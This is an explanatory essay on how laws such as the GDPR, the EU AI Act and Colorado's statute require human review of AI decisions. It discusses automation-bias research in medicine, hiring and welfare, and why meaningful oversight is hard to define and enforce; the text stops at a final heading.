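# Why laws requiring human oversight of AI are hard to design and easy for industry to game

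## What do laws mean when they require human oversight of AI?

Public agencies and companies use AI systems to help decide who receives welfare benefits, who gets a loan or a job, and how long a convicted person stays in prison. Many laws permit this only if a person reviews, supervises or is able to stop the system. These requirements, called oversight duties here, differ a good deal in what the person must do, when, and for what purpose.

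### A benefit claim

Suppose a woman applies for housing benefit. The welfare agency feeds her application to an AI system, which compares it with past claims and returns a score that marks her as probably ineligible. An official opens the file, looks at the score and signs the refusal.

The official here is the reviewer, the person assigned to carry out the oversight. If the official had paid the claim despite the score, that departure from the system's output would have been an override. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. The company that developed the system and sold it to the agency is the provider, which some American laws call the "developer". The provider and the deployer control different parts of the reviewer's job. The provider designs the screen the official looks at, and the agency sets how many files the official must clear in a day.

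*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes an algorithm that the Austrian Public Employment Service used to help decide what help to offer job seekers. The agency praised the algorithm for its objectivity and precision. When the public grew worried, the agency called it only a "second opinion" that a human still had to review.

In the housing case, the official is a human in the loop, because no decision on the claim takes effect until the official signs. The agency could instead have a human on the loop, letting the system send out refusals by itself while the official watches a dashboard and stops any letter that looks wrong. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch. If the official is off sick, files pile up under the first arrangement,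 but letters still go out under the second.

Engineers have often treated human oversight as a matter of degree. On one well-known scale of automation, a computer that acts only if a human approves is one step below a computer that gives the human a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that this step is larger than it looks, because the second computer acts if the human does nothing.

Putting a person in the loop or on the loop does not guarantee that the person is paying attention. An official who clicks "approve" on every file is in the loop, but Baum and Laux would not call that official an overseer, and they think a well-prepared supervisor on the loop may protect people better. They reserve the word "oversight" for people on the loop, because they consider someone who must act for the process to run to be part of the process. Lawmakers have mostly used the word for both arrangements.

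In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) would rather drop the term "loop" altogether. It comes from control engineering, where a machine's sensors send readings to a controller, which sends instructions back. A decision on a benefit claim has no such return path, so the term suggests a kind of control that may not exist. By analogy with "greenwashing", they use "humanwashing" for language that makes a system look good by mentioning a human whose effect nobody has shown. Their criticism of the term seems fair, but it does less to weaken the underlying distinction, because whether a decision takes effect without a person is a fact about how an agency has set up its work.

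A person can also review a decision after it is made. The woman receives her refusal and asks for a human to reconsider it. Several important laws rely on this kind of review, which costs the deployer much less than reviewing every decision because most people will never ask for it. Green points out that it also puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, who may not know they have a right to review.

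### What the person is there for

Lawmakers have wanted three things from oversight. The first is fewer errors, as when an official notices that the system has mixed up two applicants with the same name. The second is respect for the person affected. Thomas Helbing's legal commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, ties the European restriction on automated decisions to human dignity and describes it as protection against becoming the mere object of a machine decision. On this view, the applicant is owed a person's attention to her circumstances even if the machine would have decided correctly. The third is someone the applicant can ask for reasons and a superior or a court can hold accountable for the decision. Wilson and colleagues adopt a similar list (compliance, dignity and responsibility) from Eggert's work on military AI, which treats the three as separate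 problems.

They are separate because an arrangement can deliver one without the others. Suppose a system scores 1,000 claims and gets 40 wrong. A conscientious official reads every file, listens to every applicant, signs each letter, and overrides the system 100 times, 20 correctly and 80 wrongly. The official has corrected half of the system's mistakes but raised the number of wrong decisions from 40 to 100. If only errors mattered, the agency should have left the system alone, but then nobody would have considered any applicant's case. An official who signs everything unread leaves the errors at 40 and puts a name on each decision, but could hardly explain any of them. How often real reviewers resemble either official is an empirical question, and Green reads the evidence pessimistically.

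Green also finds a conflict between the reasons for using an algorithm and the reasons for adding a person. Agencies adopt algorithms to apply the same criteria to everyone, but they add people so that someone can depart from those criteria when a case is unusual. More discretion tends to mean less consistency, and policies that require both rarely specify how much of each.

Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. COMPAS is a commercial tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because, it said, the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, since it can only improve sentencing by changing some. This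 objection works well against the court's reason for upholding Loomis's sentence, but less well against the more modest idea that a score may be one consideration among several, which is how most defenders of these tools describe the scores.

For the first aim, at least, tests should measure what the person and the system produce together, as Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia, argues in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"*. Gillis separates automation, where an agency carries out the algorithm's decision directly, from assistance, where the algorithm informs a person who decides. An oversight duty usually turns automation into assistance. Yet the Canadian and Washington State policies that Gillis examined, and the EU's AI Act as first proposed, required tests of the algorithm alone. Such tests can mislead. In a formal model that Gillis built with two co-authors, removing information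 such as race or sex from an algorithm could leave the final disparities unchanged, or even widen them, when the person reading its output was biased.

### Three kinds of policy

Green's article surveys what policymakers have written about human oversight of algorithms. Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and followed leads in academic papers and news stories. Green also collected documents about controversial American risk tools: those that courts use on defendants, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare workers in Pennsylvania use to help decide which reports of neglect to investigate. Green kept the 41 documents that discussed how people should use or oversee an algorithm, and sorted them by the principle that each one stressed most.

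| What the document stresses | Total | Laws and bills | Official guidance | Documents on US risk tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No "solely" automated decisions, or limits on them | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Human discretion | 14 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The best-known restriction on "solely" automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It limits decisions made without human involvement, but does not strictly require human oversight. Human involvement is part of the scope test, the condition that determines whether a law applies, so involving a human can take a decision outside the article.

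Policies that stress discretion leave the decision to a person. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, for example, states that when a federal decision is likely to have a high impact, "the final decision must be made by a human". Makers of risk tools have also favored this approach. The developer of COMPAS wrote that staff should use their professional judgment and override the computed risk where appropriate.

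Policies that ask for "meaningful" input address the worry that a human can be present and do nothing. Washington State, for instance, lets its agencies use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only if those decisions are subject to "meaningful human review". None of the seven documents precisely defined "meaningful", but Green found three recurring elements: the reviewer has the competence and authority to disagree with the system, understands how it works, and weighs all the relevant information instead of relying on its output.

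Of the 23 laws and bills, 20 fall into the least demanding group, and the word "meaningful" appeared mostly in guidance. We can't assume these proportions hold for oversight policies in general, because Green found the documents by searching rather than sampling. Ten of the fourteen "discretion" documents were included because Green looked for papers on two controversial groups of tools. The survey also concentrates on government and predates the final text of the AI Act, so its categories are more durable than its proportions.

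Even those have started to merge. The United Kingdom's amended GDPR, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. So a British company can no longer avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by having someone press a button, at least as the law is worded.

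### The main laws

Four laws matter most for what oversight duties now require.

- Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that other legislation authorises; under the contract and consent exceptions they can still demand that a human step in.
- The EU AI Act, whose Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems (those in the categories that carry the Act's strictest duties short of a ban), became law in 2024, but EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay it, as Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes.
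- California's privacy regulations, which the state's privacy regulator adopted in July 2025 according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*, let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions, but only where the technology replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, in the words that Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits* quotes.
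- Colorado's 2026 law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), replaces a broader act of 2024 and gives people who suffer an adverse decision in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and public benefits a right to ask for "meaningful human review".

A European agency that wanted to avoid falling under Article 22 would involve a human reviewer before refusing the woman's housing claim. In Colorado, she could ask for a human review after the refusal.

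### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule is a fixed requirement that anyone can check, such as a speed limit. A standard is a general aim, such as driving with reasonable care, and someone has to judge case by case whether it was met. Rules are predictable and treat everyone alike, while standards let the person applying them consider the circumstances.

Colorado's law has some requirements that are easy to check and others that take judgment. A deployer must send a plain-language description of an adverse decision, and of the system's part in it, within thirty days, and must keep its records for at least three years. An inspector can check both mostly by looking at dates. But the law also requires a reviewer who "does not default to the system output", and the deployer has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An inspector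 can't check either of these conditions from dates. If a reviewer agrees with the system in 98 cases out of 100, the reviewer may be deferring to it or the system may be right that often, and an inspector can't tell which from the agreement rate alone.

A precise rule can be met without any real review. If a legislature required reviewers to spend at least five minutes on every file, a company could comply by having its staff leave each file open for five minutes. A broad standard such as "genuine consideration" would rule this out, but a company acting in good faith could not be sure in advance what would satisfy it, and the regulator would have to argue the point in each dispute. Businesses that complain about vague duties therefore have a legitimate grievance, whatever else they may want. Colorado's legislature has left some of the problem to the attorney general, who must adopt clarifying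 rules by 1 January 2027.

An algorithm applies fixed criteria, and one reason to add a human reviewer is to catch cases that the criteria do not fit. If lawmakers define the reviewer's job as a list of fixed steps, compliance is easier to check, but the reviewer has less room to use the judgment they were added to provide.

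## Can people catch an AI system's errors?

A reviewer can go wrong by letting an incorrect output through or by changing a correct one. The detection rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate is the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer changes. Researchers can measure these rates only if they know the right answer in each case, which is probably why so many of the experiments come from medicine, where surgery can show whether a ligament was torn, for example. There is no equally clear way to check whether an applicant deserved an interview.

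### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output. Researchers first described it in aviation, and the EU AI Act now mentions it by name. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that covers two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows the system's wrong advice, like an official who refuses a valid claim because of a bad score. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, like an official who pays a fraudulent claim because no warning appeared. Professional pilots in early flight-simulator studies made such errors about 55% of the time, even when they had the information to catch the problem, according to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*.

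In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) considers a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest test of commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

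The experiment shows that a suggestion can strongly influence even an expert. It doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without one, and Sánchez points out that real clinical systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. The effect may not depend on automation, since in another experiment Sánchez cites, physicians did about as badly when they thought the same wrong advice came from a human expert.

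*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied omission errors. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms alone and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the tool missed 14 cancers. The median reader caught 71% of those cancers without the tool and 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that readers' eyes also settled on these images slightly less often with the tool.

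The same readers did better with the tool's false alarms. On 14 healthy cases that the tool had marked as suspicious, they correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the researchers concluded that vendors should concentrate on reducing misses, since readers may dismiss false alarms by themselves. But everyone read without the tool first, and by the second round they may have become more reluctant to call anything suspicious. That would also have made them miss more cancers and raise fewer false alarms, so the difference between the two kinds of error is less certain than the drop in detection.

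Researchers in Beijing measured both the errors that AI prevented and the errors it caused in a randomized crossover study of knee scans. They asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to check 200 MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with AI and once without, two weeks apart and in random order. With AI, the clinicians' accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Of the 8,000 diagnoses they made with AI, 833 were correct where the AI was right and the same clinician was wrong without it. Another 132 were wrong where the AI was wrong and the clinician was right without it. The researchers attributed those 132 errors, 45.5% of the 290 made with AI, to automation bias.

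That percentage is easy to misread because it is a large share of a small number of errors, and it would grow if the AI prevented more of the other errors, even if it misled no more people. A more useful figure is that when the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right on their own gave a wrong answer roughly one time in four.

Warnings did not solve the problem. Before the test, the researchers explained the AI's confidence ratings and told the clinicians not to rely on it when its confidence was low. It still misled them most in a low-confidence range. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them.

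Longer training may not solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted serious errors in ChatGPT's answers to three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. Because all the physicians had taken the course, the trial doesn't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

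### Biased advice and ignored advice

Lawmakers often want a human reviewer in hiring or lending to prevent discrimination. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarizes a résumé-screening experiment in which 528 participants worked with simulated language models that preferred candidates of certain races. The participants followed the models' recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) adds that people who worked without AI chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. The reviewers therefore passed on a bias they did not show when deciding alone.

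In a European Commission study, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair or a biased AI. EU Policy Lab (2024), the Commission's own account of the project, reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice. A later account, EU Policy Lab (2025), emphasized that they were just as likely to follow the biased AI as the fair one. Fair advice reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still had an effect.

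People who ignore most advice don't have automation bias in the usual sense. But if they reject fair and unfair advice equally often, they aren't filtering out the unfair advice. For an oversight duty, whether reviewers disagree with the system in the right cases matters more than how often they disagree.

This makes evidence from real agencies hard to interpret. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), cites the police in Durham, England, who began using a tool in 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers had the final say but often followed the tool. The EDPS calls this a classic case of automation bias, and it may be, but frequent agreement alone doesn't prove it.

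Research on American judges suggests that people also override algorithms when they shouldn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better, so overriding well is possible, but a law that gives every judge the same discretion will mostly empower judges who use it badly.

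Physicians can also fail to benefit from good advice. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases, some with GPT-4 and some without. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers did not establish why GPT-4 helped the physicians so little, but they suggested that some had dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression.

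### Rare and hidden errors

Experimenters usually plant a lot of errors, because otherwise they would need an enormous number of cases. Most reviewers at work see far fewer. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people miss more of what they are looking for as it becomes rarer. Only about 0.4% of women in North American breast screening have cancer. Wolfe was talking about cancers, but reviewers are probably also less alert to an AI error that they see only once a month. If so, experiments with frequent errors overstate how many errors reviewers catch at work, though the lack of real consequences in a laboratory may lower detection rates.

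Checking an AI's output is also dull. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of answers the AI was likely to misgrade, or to concentrate on borderline cases.

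Reviewers can't see some errors if they look at one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez explains that clinicians had seen the alerts one patient at a time, so they couldn't judge how well the model worked overall.

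Discrimination can be equally hard to spot. Sánchez also reviews an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected patients for extra care. The algorithm used past medical spending as a stand-in for illness, and because less is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, it selected too few Black patients. A nurse reading one patient's file could hardly have noticed the problem. When the researchers replaced spending with a direct measure of illness in a simulation, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

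### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also get worse at a task once a system does it for them. The World Economic Forum commentary gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years checking contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what they leave out. If skills fade this way, overseers could become less capable as AI improves.

The best-known evidence comes from a Polish colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four centers that introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel, and compared the procedures they performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after. They may have lost skill, but the study had no comparison group, so they may instead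 have seen different patients.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss in Norway. They tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it, a difference well within what chance would produce. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI (39.5%, up from 31.9%), but showed no clear lasting benefit or harm after they stopped using it.

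The Norwegian study's phases were planned in advance and it covered more procedures, so it deserves at least as much weight as the Polish one. But its data on less experienced doctors are limited, since three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The results for the experienced doctors, who more closely match the Polish group, are compatible with a small loss but not easily with one as large as in Poland. Both studies measured how well doctors find growths unaided, but an oversight duty relies on the slightly different skill of noticing the AI's errors, which neither study tested.

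### When people and AI do well together

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI is a Swedish trial of breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the standard method, in which two readers look at each scan. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading work by 44%. According to Sánchez, cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI, so readers using it probably weren't missing dangerous tumors more often. The Radiological Society of North America reported that 12 radiologists also detected cancer more accurately with AI in a study of 150 women's scans.

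These trials rightly judged accuracy by what people and AI achieved together, but they didn't measure how many of the AI's errors the readers caught. A technical fault in Pennsylvania provides more direct evidence. It caused the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to show child welfare workers some wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that the workers were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. The workers were doing their ordinary jobs, and no one had warned them that the scores might be faulty.

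One likely reason is that the workers had other information about the family, so they did not have to judge the score on its own. Sánchez offers a related explanation for the medical results. A doctor can easily check a spot that AI marks on an image by looking at it, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes nearly as much thought as making one from scratch. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits both the Swedish trial and the disappointing one with GPT-4.

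*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than whichever was better alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of AI tools for clinicians and found that the tools improved decisions in some cases but not in others.

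Researchers have also tried to help reviewers tell good advice from bad.

- **Accuracy cues.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three with planted errors. Those who also saw an accuracy rating and a colored traffic light for each answer scored 7.6 percentage points higher. Three other language models supplied the ratings, so the physicians were partly relying on one automated system to check another.
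- **Explanations.** In a 2026 experiment that AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* covers, radiologists followed plausible but wrong advice in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 33.9%. Explanations lowered both rates. But explanations did not significantly help clinicians in an earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues, the subject of AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.
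- **Withholding doubtful advice.** The Beijing researchers estimated what would have happened if the AI had stayed silent on the 16 knee scans where it was most likely to mislead. It would have misled clinicians 41.7% less often and lost only 3.2% of its useful corrections, though total errors would have fallen by a more modest 8.6%.

### The break-even calculation

Whether review reduces errors depends on the system's error rate as well as on the reviewer. Assume that every decision is a yes or a no and that all errors are equally costly. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false override rate. The reviewer removes a share *d* × *e* of all cases from the errors and adds a share *f* × (1 − *e*), so review reduces errors only if

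*d* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

Without review, a system that gets 5% of 1,000 cases wrong makes 50 errors. A reviewer who catches 30% of them removes 15. But if the same reviewer wrongly changes 5% of the 950 correct decisions, that adds 47.5 errors on average, and the total rises from 50 to 82.5.

In other words, more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. This gets harder as the system improves, because there are fewer errors to find and more correct decisions to overturn by mistake.

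| System's error rate | The detection rate must exceed the false override rate by a factor of | Highest false override rate a reviewer can afford if they catch 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.03% |

Good reviewers can correct more errors than they introduce. In the knee study, the AI was wrong in about 9% of diagnoses. The clinicians gave the right answer in roughly two-thirds of those cases, and gave a wrong one in only about 0.7% of the cases where the AI was right. Their detection rate was about 100 times their false override rate, and they needed a ratio of only 10 to reduce errors overall. The error rate fell from about 9% to 3.6%. At the same two rates, they would still reduce errors as long as the AI was wrong more than around 1% of the time.

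Reviewers' detection and false override rates might change as the system improves, however. An improved system has probably stopped making the obvious mistakes, so the remaining ones will be harder to catch, and reviewers may pay less attention. Urging them to be more suspicious could raise the detection rate, but is likely to raise the false override rate too, because they would also distrust some correct outputs.

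The example also assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Suppose that the 1,000 cases are all refusals of housing benefit, and 50 of them are wrong. The reviewer in the example approves claims from 15 eligible people and 47.5 ineligible ones. An agency could reasonably accept that if it thinks that wrongly refusing a claim is more than about 3.2 times as bad as wrongly paying one. It could also send reviewers only the cases where the system is most often wrong, so that they could be less accurate and still improve on the system's decisions.

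Suppose an AI system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and wrongly changing a correct decision does as much harm as missing an error. Even a reviewer who caught every error would do harm overall if they also wrongly changed more than one in 99 correct decisions. As a system gets more accurate, reviewing all of its decisions becomes harder to justify on accuracy alone, so the case for a reviewer has to rest more on dignity and accountability.

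## Why is it hard to write a duty of meaningful oversight?

The experiments suggest that reviewers do better when they have information of their own and can see the system's mistakes. A legislature can require a company or agency to supply the information, but requiring the reviewer to think about it is harder because an inspector can't directly check what someone thought. Lawmakers in the EU and Colorado have responded by listing what a reviewer must have or be able to do.

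### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

Article 14 is mainly a duty on the provider, who must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

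- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Suppose a company sells a scoring system to the housing agency from the earlier example. To comply with Article 14, it might put an override button next to the score, explain in the manual which applicants the system tends to misjudge, and display a warning about relying on the score too much. If the official then signs every refusal without pressing the button, the company hasn't necessarily broken the article, because it concerns what the official is able to do.

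Article 26 requires the deployer, here the agency, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could be read to include enough time to read the files, but an agency can't tell from the article whether 50 or 500 files a day are too many.

The Act is more exact about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera footage against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for police, border and asylum authorities. An inspector can easily count the people, but the second check may add very little if the second person knows that the first has agreed.

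### No threshold, and more than one company

The Act sets no threshold for "effective" oversight. NHS breast screening readers typically caught 39% of the cancers that their AI tool had missed, and Article 14 does not settle whether that counts as effective oversight.

There are decent reasons for not specifying a detection rate. The Act covers factory machinery, exam grading and border control, and no single rate would suit all of them. In hiring, regulators often couldn't measure one. But the omission leaves the question to European technical standards, which are still missing, and eventually to the courts.

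The Act also divides the duty between companies in a way that doesn't match the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, compare Articles 14 and 26 with the psychological research. The provider controls the screen and the instructions. The deployer controls the reviewer's workload, training and working environment, and whether anyone holds the reviewer accountable for the result. All of these can affect automation bias, and the bias occurs at the deployer's premises, but only Article 14, which covers providers, mentions it. Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers plausibly have a matching duty, because "competence" and "training" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14. That reading seems sensible, but an agency that doesn't want to pay for smaller caseloads can point out that the text doesn't state this duty.

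A third company may also hold information that the reviewer needs. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines how a recruitment system could comply with the Act, drawing on work with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. In its example, the system uses another company's language model to read résumés, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. The firm that builds the system is responsible for its compliance, but the model's supplier may not give the firm the technical details it needs. The firm then can't pass those details on to the employer, whose recruiter has to judge the shortlist without knowing much about how the model produced it.

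### "Remain aware" of automation bias

As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The European Parliament had warned that people might trust AI more than their own judgment, and had referred to experiments. But the drafting history doesn't show why lawmakers chose only this bias, or why they required only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of it.

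Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat this as a duty to display a notice. The Beijing knee study suggests that a notice might achieve little, since the clinicians had heard a warning about the danger and still failed to recognize it in their own work.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, a provider must succeed in making reviewers aware of automation bias, and a notice alone shouldn't be enough. But a regulator would then have to prove that the provider had failed, which is hard because awareness is a state of mind. Criminal courts routinely infer states of mind, but automation bias is harder to infer than intent.

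When an official wrongly refuses a single claim for housing benefit, they may have deferred to the AI system's score, or they may have misread a payslip and reached the same wrong answer independently. Researchers separate these explanations by collecting many decisions, usually in an experiment. Recreating an agency's work as an experiment after something has gone wrong would probably cost too much and take too long. A standard psychological test for automation bias might be cheaper, but nobody has established one that courts could rely on, and psychologists still disagree about how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behavior.

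This leaves expert witnesses, which Laux and Ruschemeier consider the most practical option for now. An expert could examine what the agency told its officials about automation bias and when they signed each decision. If an official signed 200 refusals ten seconds apart, the expert could reasonably conclude that the official hadn't read the files. An official who took four minutes over each one would be much harder to judge.

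Proving bias also requires some idea of what an unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from research by Langer and colleagues, in which the provider of a hiring system treats a shortlist as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest rate for any group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the shortlist fails the provider's test. But one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an employer could reasonably attribute the gap to chance. European discrimination law has relied less on statistics than on context, so it doesn't settle whether the shortlist is fair either. Until we decide that, we can't say whether a recruiter who approves the shortlist has overlooked an error.

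Laux and Ruschemeier discuss requiring providers and deployers to reduce automation bias, but find the research too unsettled to say which measures would work. They also point to the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even after evidence shows that it is more accurate than a person. A provider worried about Article 14 might attach a warning to every output saying that it may be wrong. Reviewers would then override correct outputs more often, which would harm the deployer and the people affected. As the break-even calculation showed, when a system is accurate, even a small rise in the false override rate can cancel out the benefit of the errors that reviewers catch.

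Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that companies have to keep up with it. This is better than writing one fixed theory of bias into law. But the findings often conflict. Explanations helped radiologists in one experiment and made no significant difference to clinicians in another, so a company could choose whichever study supported the cheaper design. Testing each oversight arrangement on real reviewers would avoid this, but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that European lawmakers or standards bodies are very willing to require something so expensive.

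### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a group of lawyers, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists try to supply the definition that the Act lacks. They start from the idea that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and argue that it is effective if and only if the overseer meets four conditions.

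- **Causal power.** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work gives the person no such power, and neither does a right to object if the organization ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to recognize a risk and to know what would reduce it. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who watches over a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind will wander.
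- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk. An official who only wants to clear the queue before lunch doesn't meet this condition.

Sterz and colleagues argue that someone who meets the conditions of power, access and self-control is morally responsible for what happens. They therefore summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

A law can't reach all four equally well. The table applies them to the official in the housing agency.

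| Condition | What an inspector can check | What the inspector will find hard to see |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Whether the official may override the score, and whether an override changes the decision | Whether managers quietly hold overrides against the official |
| Epistemic access | Which documents and explanations the official could open | Whether the official read and understood them |
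| Self-control | Caseload, shift length and breaks | Whether the official's attention lapsed on a particular file |
| Fitting intentions | Targets and bonuses that reward speed | What the official actually wanted |

Causal power is the easiest condition to check, since an inspector can test whether the overseer's controls work. Intentions are harder, because the inspector can do little more than look at incentives. If Sterz and colleagues are right that all four conditions are necessary, oversight can satisfy a law that verifies only power and access and still be ineffective, for example when a bored official signs everything.

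Copying the conditions into a statute probably wouldn't solve the problem either. Sterz and colleagues require "sufficient" power and "suitable" access, which are no more exact than "effective". The NHS readers had the authority to disagree with the tool, the same images as before, years of experience, and presumably a desire to find cancer. Yet when they used the tool, they caught far fewer of the cancers it missed than they did without it. If Sterz and colleagues are right, at least one condition must have failed, but nobody inspecting the screening room would have known until someone measured the results. The conditions are therefore more useful for working out why oversight failed than for certifying in advance that it will work.

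### Colorado's definition

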